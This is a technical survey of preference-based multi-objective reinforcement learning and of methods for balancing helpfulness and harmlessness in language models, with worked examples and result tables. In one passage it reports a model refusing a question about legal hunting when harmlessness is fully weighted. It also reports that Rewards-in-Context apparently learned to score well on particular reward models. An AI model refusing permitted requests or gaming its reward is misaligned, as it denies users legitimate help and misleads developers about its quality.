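A city's residents are unlikely to weight values the same way, and learning a separate policy for each of them would take a lot of data. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small number of groups. Their method, SVSL-P, assumes that people largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them, so it learns one vector reward for everybody and one weighting for each group.

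Each person compares pairs of runs on several criteria. For example, a resident might say which of two deliveries was faster, which was more careful and which was better overall. People answer according to their own priorities, whereas Mu and colleagues attach a weighting to every question.

Three measures, all between 0 and 1, describe the result:

- *Coherence* is the share of people's answers about single values that the learned rewards predict correctly.
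- *Representativeness* is the share of people's overall choices that their group's weighting predicts correctly, averaged over people.
- *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which two groups' weightings disagree, taken for the two most similar groups.

Suppose the two neighbours with speed weights of 0.8 and 0.3 each compare A, B and C in pairs. They agree on which policies are faster and which are more careful, so coherence can be 1. Overall, the first neighbour ranks the policies A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. A single group with a speed weight of 0.55 would rank them A, C, B. This ranking predicts two of the first neighbour's three choices and one of the second's, so representativeness is 0.5. With a group for each neighbour, representativeness and conciseness are both 1.

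Adding groups tends to improve representativeness, but the groups become more alike. SVSL-P puts coherence first. It then tries to minimise (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which favours accurate predictions and groups that differ. Training works as follows:

1. A program learns an initial vector reward and set of groups from existing labels. It keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes adds or removes a group at random, which helps it escape poor solutions.
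2. The agent acts under the weighting of a randomly chosen group. At regular intervals, some of the people compare pairs of its runs, overall and on each value.
3. The program moves each person to the group whose weighting best predicts that person's overall choices. It merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
4. It adjusts the rewards and weightings to fit the labels, and penalises errors about single values more heavily if coherence drops.
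5. It relabels the stored steps, and the agent trains a weight-conditioned policy with envelope Q-learning, as in PbMORL. Entering a group's weighting produces the policy for that group.

### Firefighters and cars

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL-P on two simulated tasks. In the first, a firefighter can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or gather information. The values are *professionalism*, which means following good practice, and *proximity*, which means saving lives at all costs. Gathering information when little is known scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. In the second task, a car has to reach its destination (*achievement*) without endangering pedestrians (*safety*) or driving over bumps (*comfort*).

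The firefighter task had 15 simulated people with five different weightings among them, and the car task had 28 with 14. Since PbMORL does not identify groups, the researchers gave it a list of evenly spaced weightings, assigned each simulated person to the best match and dropped any weighting with no one assigned to it. The table gives averages over ten runs. *Utility loss* is the most that a user with any weighting would lose by choosing from only the groups' policies instead of the best known policies.

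| Measure | Firefighters: PbMORL | Firefighters: SVSL-P | Car: PbMORL | Car: SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups found | 2 to 4 | 4 or 5 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 6 |
| Coherence | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Representativeness | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Conciseness | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Hypervolume | 31.4 | 38.8 | 119,100 | 117,500 |
| Utility loss | 1.24 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 1.52 |

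SVSL-P was clearly better on the firefighter task. On the car task, its main advantages were higher coherence and fewer groups, and the differences in hypervolume and utility loss were small compared with the variation between runs. Higher coherence is unsurprising, because SVSL-P had labels for each value and PbMORL did not.

An earlier version of the method learned only from the initial labels, and its results show why people also need to judge the agent's new behaviour. On the firefighter task it predicted 91.5% of overall choices, about as many as PbMORL. But the policies trained on its rewards were useless, with a hypervolume of zero, because the rewards were good enough to rank the recorded runs but not to guide an agent in new situations.

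SVSL-P's groups were not always meaningful either. Some had different weightings but the same policy. On the firefighter task, only 47% of the groups' policies lay exactly on the Pareto front, compared with 41% for PbMORL.

The questions are easier than PbMORL's, but there are more of them. In each session of the firefighter task, 11 simulated people judged 300 pairs three times each, giving 9,900 labels, whereas PbMORL used 3,000. With a session every 500 steps, a full SVSL-P run of 200,000 steps would need almost four million labels. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that real applications will require far fewer.

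### Choices by real train passengers

The grouping method has also been tested on human choices, though without training an agent. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that travellers cared about comfort and about saving time and money.

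A single weighting predicted 80.7% of choices on average, and separate weightings for three groups predicted 84.5%. About 262 travellers were in a group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 in one that put 70% of the weight on time, and 38 in one that cared mostly about cost. In the time group, 23% were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. The program had no data on the purpose of anyone's trip, so this is some evidence that the groups reflected real differences.

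Even so, the data did not determine the number of groups. The paper's formal score was highest with two, but the researchers preferred three because two groups predicted choices hardly better than one.

### Reward components written by a language model

If nobody has demonstrations or labels for each value, a language model can write the reward components. For a robot opening a door, these might reward reaching the handle, turning it and using little energy. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, AAAI 2026) presents a method that uses a language model in this way and fits only the weights to human preferences. Learning a few weights takes less data than learning a neural network's parameters, and an engineer can read the weights.

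The agent first learns a policy for equal weights. Each time the weights change, training adjusts this policy instead of starting again. Each adjustment combines the usual update, which raises the return under the new weights, with a step along the Pareto front. This step is meant to stop the policy from drifting into behaviour that is worse on every component.

The paper tests the method on four simulated manipulation tasks, including unlocking a door and picking up household objects. On the two simpler tasks, it learned faster than a method that used a language model's reward without fitting weights, and it nearly matched the success rate of an expert-designed reward. It beat the expert's reward at opening a cabinet door. But each task has one clear goal, and the paper measures only how often the robot achieves it. The results suggest that tuning a reward with preferences can make it work,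 but they don't show whether the weights capture how someone trades one value against another.

### What an inferred weighting can get wrong

A person's choices reveal a weighting only if the list of objectives is right. Suppose a customer cares mostly about careful delivery but picks A over C because C's robot beeps loudly. If noise is not on the list, the choice counts as evidence for speed, and the probability that speed has more than half the weight still rises to 94%. The robot will then hurry even where noise is not an issue. The same problem occurs when a language model writes the components and leaves one out.

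A loosely defined objective can also make the inferred weights misleading. In the train survey, the researchers counted a route as more comfortable only if it had both fewer changes and a shorter time between trains. In the 28% of cases where these two conflicted, the model could give the routes any comfort scores. When it used one weighting for everyone, comfort received 99% of the weight. The researchers suspect that the model used the freedom in scoring comfort to fit choices people made for other reasons. Coherence was a perfect 1 and did not reveal the problem, because the conflicting cases had no comfort labels to check the scores against.

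The inference also assumes that people trade values off at a constant rate. A customer who judges each policy by the lower of its two scores, for example, would prefer B to both A and C, and no weighting predicts both answers. Equal weights come closest, giving the pair of answers a probability of 7%, but under equal weights the agent would run A or C, the two policies the customer rejected. Such a poor fit should make an engineer suspicious, but careless answers would produce much the same fit. The tests of SVSL-P cannot show how often the assumption fails, because all the simulated people used weighted sums.

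Weights are also hard to infer when objectives rise and fall together, because different weights can then lead to almost the same choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred weights from simulated drivers' routes through part of Shanghai. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The method inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The inferred weights led to almost the same routes and predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes, because roads that save time there also tend to save fuel.

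The error would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new road gained one point of efficiency and lost four of sustainability, with no effect on comfort. The driver would take it, since it gains 0.67 under the true weights, but an agent with the inferred weights would calculate a loss of 0.145 and avoid it. Keeping a probability for every weighting, as MORAL does, would show the uncertainty, but MORAL trains its policy only on the average weighting.

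Even an accurate weighting describes what someone chose, which may not be what they would endorse. The business travellers may have favoured speed because an employer was paying, and might weigh time differently on holiday. People also choose quickly between short clips, and psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt argue that moral judgements come mainly from fast intuitions. An engineer could show people their inferred weighting, explain what the agent would do under it and let them correct it. People would again have some difficulty judging the numbers, but they would at least have concrete behaviour to react to.

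Grouping people also risks giving those with unusual priorities a policy that suits them poorly. Suppose nine customers have a speed weight of 0.7, one has 0.45, and the program puts them all in a group with a weight of 0.7. Among A, B and C, this weighting predicts all the choices of the nine and a third of the tenth customer's, so representativeness is 0.93. The group's policy is A, which is worth 4.5 to the tenth customer, while C would be worth 5.5. In the train survey, the weightings predicted 86.5% of choices in the large comfort group and about 80% in the two smaller ones. Reporting the score of the worst-predicted person alongside the average would show who needs a different policy.

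## Trade-offs between values in language models

A company that trains a chatbot faces much the same problem as the operator of the delivery robot. It wants answers to be helpful and harmless, but a detailed answer to a question about explosives may help the person who asked while endangering other people.

In this setting, the language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The model receives its rewards when the answer is complete. Typically, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness and another its harmlessness.

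Language models are usually too large to train a separate one for every weighting of the values. Many methods also learn from a fixed dataset of answers that people have compared, instead of collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Training starts from a model that already writes well, so engineers penalise changes that take it too far from the original.

### The penalty for straying

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π₀(y|x) be the same probability for the starting model. Training with a weighting w then maximises the average of

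w·r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r lists the answer's scores and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(w·r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives a detailed answer half the time and refuses half the time. The detailed answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the refusal scores 0 and 3. With equal weights and β = 1, the weighted scores are 2 and 1.5, so the trained model gives the detailed answer 62% of the time. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, it refuses 73% of the time. The penalty makes the model's behaviour change gradually with the weighting, whereas the robot switched abruptly from one policy to another. The penalty also makes the behaviour depend on β as well as the weighting. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the model gives the detailed answer more than 99% of the time.

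The usual training process replaces w·r with one reward learned from pooled comparisons. *One Model for All* (2026) points out that this commits every user to a single average preference chosen by the developer.

### Training on fixed comparisons

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It turns the formula for the best policy around. If the policy is optimal for some reward, then the difference in reward between two answers is βd, where

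d = log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)).

DPO puts βd into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model until it predicts people's choices.

A 2024 extension called MODPO handles two values. Let h be the difference in helpfulness between the two answers, and let m be the difference in harmlessness, as scored by a reward model. If helpfulness has weight w, the model should satisfy βd = wh + (1 − w)m. MODPO rearranges this to h = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w and uses h to predict which answer people found more helpful. If the first answer is one point more helpful but two points less harmless, equal weights give βd = −0.5. Training then shifts probability towards the second answer, even though people found the first more helpful.

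Each weight needs its own MODPO run, so it helps to know beforehand whether two values conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tested two predictors of conflict that take little compute: the share of answer pairs on which the two values favour different answers, and the correlation between the two scores across the starting model's own answers.

Both predictors worked well on a dataset with human ratings. Ratings for helpfulness and correctness conflicted on only 3% of pairs, and MODPO improved both at every weight. Ratings for helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77%, and the models improved on one only by getting worse on the other. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that developers should offer a choice of trade-offs only where values conflict.

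On a dataset that GPT-4 had rated, the predictors wrongly suggested that helpfulness and truthfulness would improve together. Truthfulness fell at every weight. The trained models had started to write long, repetitive answers, and some models' answers averaged about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, scores for both values rose. Some of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text or how the reward model scored it. Each model had only one training run, so small differences between weights mean little.

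The training data can also limit how well a model satisfies several values at once. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) rewrote training questions so that each one involved several values, and reported an average gain of 4.6% in overall reward when training on all the values together.

### Averaging parameters

*Rewarded soups*, the 2023 method that also worked on the running humanoid, needs one training run per value instead of one per weighting. An engineer trains one copy of the starting model on each value and averages their parameters:

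θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_d θ_d.

Averaging the copies produces a family of models, one for each weighting of the values. This depends on the copies staying compatible, which LEMUR's separately trained control policies did not. The method doesn't train the averaged model itself, so the model's behaviour may not match the weighting. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* that averaging may work when values are correlated but not when they compete, which is when people most need a choice.

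Tsoi and Dönmez averaged pairs of MODPO models trained with neighbouring weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared the results with models trained directly at the weight in between. The averaged models' scores differed by 1.11 points for helpfulness and 1.18 for harmlessness. Using the nearest trained model instead gave gaps of 1.06 and 2.32. Averaging was therefore more accurate overall, but its helpfulness score was far off when helpfulness had a weight of 0.9.

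Later methods change which models are averaged. Bone Soups (2025) trains each model on a mixture of values and accounts for those mixtures when it averages the models' parameters. For example, if one model is trained with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two values and another with the reverse, a target of 0.6 and 0.4 requires a weighted average of their parameters, with 75% of the weight on the first model and 25% on the second.

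Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, go further. For each value, they use DPO to learn an update Δ, the change in the starting model's parameters θ₀. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between each new update and the earlier ones, so that the updates interfere less with each other. They then build models of the form

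θ(ω) = θ₀ + ω₁Δ₁ + ω₂Δ₂ + … + ω_dΔ_d

where each ω can be anything from 0 to 1 and the total need not be 1. An ordinary soup with equal weights applies half of each of two updates, whereas this method can apply both in full. Xu and colleagues call this extrapolation. They test many combinations on held-out prompts and keep the undominated ones, so the method returns a family of models.

They tested it with LLaMA-2-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness, using two public datasets. It produced better Pareto fronts than ordinary soups, MODPO, DPO with weighted losses, and DPO applied to one value after another. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed on one dataset.

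| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither part | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Extrapolation only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Less dependent updates only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Making the updates less dependent produced most of the gain. Extrapolation helped a lot without that step, but added only about 0.1 to each score when applied after it.

### Putting the trade-off in the prompt

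Rewards-in-Context (2024) needs only one model. An engineer writes each training answer's reward scores into its prompt, and the model learns to produce answers that match them. A user can then request particular scores, but some combinations are impossible, such as top scores for both speed and care in the robot example. Someone therefore has to know the range of each reward and convert a weighting of the rewards into attainable scores.

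Newer methods write the weighting itself into the prompt and train the model on the weighted reward. MAESTRO, which Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, introduced in October 2026, also adjusts which weightings it practises. It repeats three steps:

1. A program draws weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, adds an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" to each prompt, and scores the answers.
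2. It shifts the distribution towards the weightings with the lowest weighted scores.
3. It draws new weightings from the shifted distribution, and PPO trains the model on the weighted rewards of its answers.

A policy can score low on a weighting even when more training would not help. The robot can score 10 when either speed or care has all the weight, but at most 5 when they are weighted equally, however long it trains. If weightings are chosen for training because their scores are low, the policy could therefore keep training on the middle ones after it has nothing left to learn there.

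Even so, the adjustment helped MAESTRO cover trade-offs between humour and helpfulness that three fixed distributions missed. Using LLaMA-2-7B, MAESTRO had a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context, Panacea (which builds the weighting into the network's layers) and a separate run for each weighting. This held on all three pairs of values for which the paper reports hypervolume. On one task, MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, compared with 19 for Rewarded Soups, 20 for Rewards-in-Context and 102 for eleven separate runs.

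One test prompt asked which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, bears and other game. With equal weights, it added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer, although the question was about a legal activity.

Lee and colleagues also scored the same answers with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did far worse than before, which suggests it had learned to score well on particular reward models. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) likewise found that Rewards-in-Context often deteriorated sharply when humour and harmlessness conflicted.

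Before this training, writing weights into the prompt barely changed the model's answers. After training on one pair of values, the model covered a range four to five times as wide on another pair, so it had learned something general about following weights. LLaMA-2-7B dates from 2023, and newer models may follow such instructions better without special training. These tests show that users can change a research model's scores. Evidence that users of a deployed product got the balance they wanted would be stronger.

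### PAMA: stopping where no small change helps every value

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, present PAMA, which trains a single model and doesn't ask for a weighting. It aims for a *Pareto stationary* point, where no small change to the parameters improves every value at once. For each value i, let gᵢ be the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises that value fastest. The point is Pareto stationary if some non-negative weights c, adding up to one, make the gradients cancel:

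c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + c_d g_d = 0.

This condition is necessary for a policy to be on the Pareto front but does not guarantee it, because a larger change might still improve every objective. The formula also assigns a weight to each gradient. If one gradient is twice as long as the other and points the opposite way, the longer one gets a weight of 1/3 and the shorter one 2/3. Nobody chose these weights, which depend on where training stopped.

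Comparing gradients with billions of entries takes a lot of computation, so PAMA uses each answer's *advantage* on each value, meaning how much better than expected it scored. It sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses the weights that bring the combined advantage as close to zero as possible. This puts all the weight on the smallest advantage. For example, an answer that is 3 points better than expected for humour and 1 point better for length counts as 1 point better. An answer that is worse than expected on either value counts as zero.

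If a program applies this rule to each answer separately, training can stop too early. Suppose a model gives three answers equally often. Compared with the average, the first scores +3 for humour and −1 for length, the second scores −1 and +3, and the third scores −2 for both. Giving the third answer less often and the other two more often would improve both values. But no answer is above average on both, so PAMA would change nothing. He and Maghsudi's convergence proof shows that PAMA's combined update shrinks to zero, but in this example the update is zero before either value has improved.

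In the experiments, PAMA did best on the smallest model. The baselines were a fixed weighted sum and MGDA-UB, an earlier method that balances gradients.

| Model and value | PAMA | Weighted sum | MGDA-UB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, positive sentiment | 2.32 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| GPT-2, length | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, harmlessness | 0.44 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, length | 3.14 | 5.35 | 9.08 |

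With GPT-2, which has 125 million parameters, PAMA beat both baselines on both values. With LLaMA-2-7B, it produced the most harmless answers but also the shortest, at about 440 characters against 1,270 for MGDA-UB. The paper nevertheless describes PAMA's length score as strong. A middle-sized model trained for humour and length improved on both. Answer length is a poor measure of anything people value, and the two larger models had only one run each.

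PAMA does not let users choose a different balance. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns directly from comparisons and converges to a similar kind of point, but respects weights that the user sets. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

### A floor is a weighting in another form

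Instead of weighting harmlessness against helpfulness, a developer can demand a minimum level of harmlessness and make the model as helpful as possible above it. Let R₁ be average helpfulness, R₂ average harmlessness and b the floor. The problem is to maximise R₁ subject to R₂ ≥ b. The standard way to solve it introduces a *multiplier* λ, which is zero or positive, and maximises

R₁ + λ(R₂ − b).

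Because b is a fixed number, the policy that maximises this expression also maximises R₁ + λR₂. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a weighted sum, with weights of 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on harmlessness. At the optimum, raising harmlessness by one more point lowers helpfulness by λ.

Suppose the best available combinations satisfy R₁² + R₂² = 100, so the Pareto front is a quarter of a circle. With a floor of 6 on harmlessness, helpfulness can reach 8, because 64 + 36 = 100. The slope of the circle at that point gives λ = 6/8 = 0.75. Raising the floor from 6 to 6.1 confirms this, since helpfulness falls from 8 to about 7.92, a loss of about 0.75 for each point of harmlessness gained.

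| Floor on harmlessness | Best helpfulness | Multiplier | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 9.5 | 3.12 | 3.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A developer who sets the floor at 8 therefore gets the same model as one who chooses weights of 0.43 and 0.57.

The match does not hold where the front curves inwards. If the robot may not mix policies and must score at least 4 for care, the fastest choice is B, which no weighting selects. Language models avoid this problem because they sample their answers and the floor applies to average scores. The penalty for straying also removes ties between mixtures, so each weighting has a single best policy.

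Training programs can find the multiplier automatically. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) describes how Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, sets a limit on average harm and raises the multiplier whenever the model exceeds that limit.

### MOPO: floors that follow the model

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply floors to a fixed dataset of comparisons, without separate reward models. Their method, MOPO, maximises the chance that the model's answer beats a reference answer on a primary value, subject to a minimum chance of winning on each other value. The solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer y by a factor proportional to

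e^((p(y) + λ·q(y))/τ)

where p(y) is the chance that y wins on the primary value, q(y) lists its chances on the others, and τ sets the penalty for straying. The multipliers λ are again weights. To guard against errors in the data, MOPO applies each floor to a cautious estimate of the win rate.

Because the right level for each floor is unknown in advance, MOPO regularly resets it to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. With a fraction of 0.9, a win rate could in principle fall by a tenth at every reset and reach about 35% of its original level after ten resets. In practice, usually no one has stated a standard for the floors, so the developer's main decisions are which value to call primary and how large to make the fraction.

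Agnihotri and colleagues tested five models, from the small phi-1.5 to Llama-3.1-8B. The values were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour for a chatbot, and accuracy and general quality for summaries. On Zephyr-7B with three values, MOPO was ahead on two:

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
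| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

PARM, a 2025 method that takes a weighting from the user, was more harmless than MOPO here. On Mistral-7B it was also slightly more helpful, with no loss of harmlessness. These results do not support the paper's general claim that MOPO's models dominate the baselines. Each MOPO run produces one model, so another trade-off requires another run. The researchers set floors by hand to trace a Pareto front and to keep answers within a chosen range of lengths.

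### MAP: a target for every value

Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, treat all the values alike. The user sets a target for each, and MAP looks for the policy that meets every target while straying as little as possible from the starting model. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(λ·r(x, y)).

A program finds the multipliers by collecting sample answers from the starting model (2,000 in the experiments) and maximising λ·c − log Z(λ), where c lists the targets and Z(λ) is the average of e^(λ·r) over the samples. If the search doesn't converge, no policy can meet the targets. Users learn this before any compute-intensive training begins.

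Users can state a target as a percentile of the starting model's scores. The table shows the multipliers for three targets with OPT-1.3B, a small model. The program also had to maintain diversity, coherence and fluency.

| Target percentile | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 2.53 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 60th | 6.30 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 70th | 12.77 | 1.53 | 1.69 |

The ratio between two values' multipliers is the exchange rate between those values. When a user asks for the 70th percentile on every value, a point of harmlessness is worth 1.69/1.53, or about 1.1, points of helpfulness, though the user never stated that rate. OPT-1.3B could not reach the 80th percentile, but the larger Llama-2-7B-chat could.

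MAP can use the multipliers without retraining. The starting model writes 16 answers and a program picks one at random, favouring those with a high weighted score. With the 70th-percentile targets, this raised helpfulness from −1.47 to −1.29 and harmlessness from 0.25 to 0.66. One model can serve any number of trade-offs this way, but it must write extra answers each time.

The other option, fine-tuning a separate model for each set of targets, worked much less well. With the same targets, harmlessness rose to 0.97 but helpfulness fell to −2.28, and coherence dropped from 0.43 to 0.10 even though MAP was supposed to preserve it. MAP's guarantee applies to the ideal policy, and a fine-tuned network may end up far from that policy. Wang and colleagues found that MAP improved on the starting model, or came close to doing so, on both plotted values more often than random weightings, mixed DPO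 data or averaged DPO models did.

### Why people may still prefer floors

Agnihotri and colleagues question what weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. A required minimum for one value, such as safety, can be easier to interpret. If a company promises that its chatbot will refuse at least 99% of requests for help with weapons, outsiders can send it such requests and count the refusals, but they cannot test in the same way whether it gives safety a weight of 0.4.

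A floor on harmlessness also doesn't depend on how the developer measures helpfulness. Doubling the helpfulness scale doubles the multiplier and leaves the model unchanged, whereas with fixed weights the same change would shift the balance towards helpfulness. Safety specialists can therefore propose a floor and justify it by the harm it prevents, without first agreeing on a common unit with the people responsible for helpfulness.

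But a floor on harmlessness doesn't show how much helpfulness meeting it sacrifices. In the quarter-circle example, a seemingly modest increase in harmlessness from 8 to 9.5 almost halves helpfulness. If a developer published the multiplier along with the floor, people could see how much helpfulness was lost for the last point of harmlessness and argue about whether it was worth it.

Floors can also protect people less than they seem to. Paunova recommends treating safety as a hard constraint, but the limit in Safe RLHF applies to an average. A model that scores 10 for harmlessness on nine answers and −30 on the tenth still averages 6. Protecting people from answers like the tenth requires limiting how often they occur or checking each answer.

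Floors and weightings also give different results when the model improves. Suppose better training enlarges the quarter circle from a radius of 10 to 12. A developer who keeps the floor at 6 gets 10.4 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, so all the improvement goes to helpfulness. A developer who keeps the weights of 0.57 and 0.43, which produced the same model as the floor before the improvement, gets 9.6 and 7.2. Under the floor, the multiplier drops from 0.75 to 0.58, so harmlessness counts for less than it did.

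## Who picks from the set, and what the set leaves out

A developer who releases a single model has fixed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for everyone who uses it. If the developer trains a set of policies instead, somebody still has to choose the balance after training ends. Suppose engineers have trained and tested the delivery robot's policies A, B and C and hand over each policy's returns for speed and care. The next step depends mostly on how many people have to share the same policy.

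### Separate agents and shared ones

If the two neighbours each have a robot, one can run A and the other C without any need to agree.

*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of tools for choosing among trade-offs, describes the dispute over the Nile. Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia need a schedule for monthly water releases from four reservoirs over 20 years. The objectives include avoiding water shortages in Egypt and Sudan and generating electricity in Egypt and Ethiopia. A program can compute many schedules, but the countries can follow only one, so they also have to agree on who picks it.

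The quickest solution is to let the operator pick a policy from the set. The operator needs each policy's returns in meaningful units, such as minutes and near misses, with separate figures for people who are not customers. But a delivery company earns money from speed and is not exposed to the danger its robots pose to pedestrians.

For a vote, everyone affected has to rank the policies. If the vote uses the Borda count, the result also depends on which policies are on the ballot. For the two neighbours, adding D turns a three-way tie between A, B and C into a win for B. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids this by comparing each policy with every possible policy instead of a short list. A policy's score from each person is the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. The scores don't depend on which policies an algorithm returned, and doubling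 one person's rewards doesn't change them. The same approach supports a veto, under which 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer more than 40% of the alternatives to it. The method needs a full model of the environment, which has to be fairly small, and even then some of the voting rules are hard to compute.

Bargaining depends on what each side gets without a deal, and a table of returns does not include this. Suppose that without a robot, the neighbours would use a courier worth 3 to each. Policy A is worth no more than the courier to the second neighbour, and policy C is worth less than the courier to the first. Of the three policies, only B, worth 4 to each, benefits both. If they can alternate between A and C, they do better still, averaging 5 each.

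A regulator can rule out policies that fall below a floor and let others choose from the rest. To do this, it needs each policy's returns on the objectives that protect the public, from tests it can repeat. The set also has to contain good policies above the floor. Suppose the floor for care is 4 and the set holds only A and C, as it would with a method based on weighted sums. Customers are then left with C, although B also meets the floor and is faster.

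### Voting while the agent runs

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives*, let drivers keep voting after a traffic light is in service. They start with a simulated light at a crossing of two roads, trained to minimise the number of times cars stop. It learned to keep one road on green and the other on red forever, which meant that cars on the green road never stopped and cars on the red road stopped only once.

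Their alternative trains a separate network for each objective. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the junction vote for an objective. Under majority voting, the winning objective gets all the weight. Under proportional voting, each objective gets a weight equal to its share of the votes. Suppose the network for fewer stops gives keeping the current signal a score of 0.9 and changing it 0.1, while the network for shorter waits gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If four drivers vote for fewer stops and six for shorter waits, majority voting changes the signal. Proportional voting keeps it, because keeping it scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 and changing it scores 0.46.

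The ratings still depend on units. If an engineer measured waits in half-minutes instead of minutes, the ratings from the network for shorter waits would become about 0.16 and 0.84, and proportional voting would change the signal too. Korecki and colleagues report better overall results for speeds, stops and waits in their simulation. They consider drivers impartial because drivers vote on a goal for the whole junction without knowing exactly how it will affect them. But a driver waiting at a red light has a good idea of which goal would help them, and pedestrians have no vote.

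### How people choose from a finished set

With five objectives, a set can contain hundreds of solutions. The survey by Osika and colleagues covers tools that chart these solutions, group similar ones, and test how each would perform if conditions changed. It found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are or what help they need, and most tools rely on researchers' assumptions or, at best, on anecdotes.

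The most direct evidence comes from an earlier experiment in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018). Its program estimates how much a user would like each option and how uncertain each estimate is, then repeatedly shows the option with the best prospect of improving on the user's current favourite. It assumes only that more of an objective is never worse, not that the user's preferences follow a weighted sum. Users either compare the new option with their favourite or insert it into a ranking of everything seen so far.

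Fifty people recruited online tried the program on job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. In one minute they answered about 15 paired comparisons or 8 to 10 ranking questions. They found similarly good jobs either way, but most preferred ranking. They were choosing for a fictional person whose tastes the researchers had described, so the test does not show how well people find what they themselves want.

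The researchers then worked with the city of Amsterdam on one of its busiest traffic areas. They simulated 256 settings of the traffic controls, scored them on 11 objectives for delays and queues, and kept the 75 that no other setting dominated. Two city experts used the program to search these. They looked at 20 and 22 settings when comparing pairs but only 8 and 12 when ranking, and their searches took from just under two minutes to just over six. Both chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs, so at least one expert's choice depended on the method. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) offers a way to handle such inconsistency. Its user study measured each person's weights by four methods and kept the range of answers instead of a single weighting.

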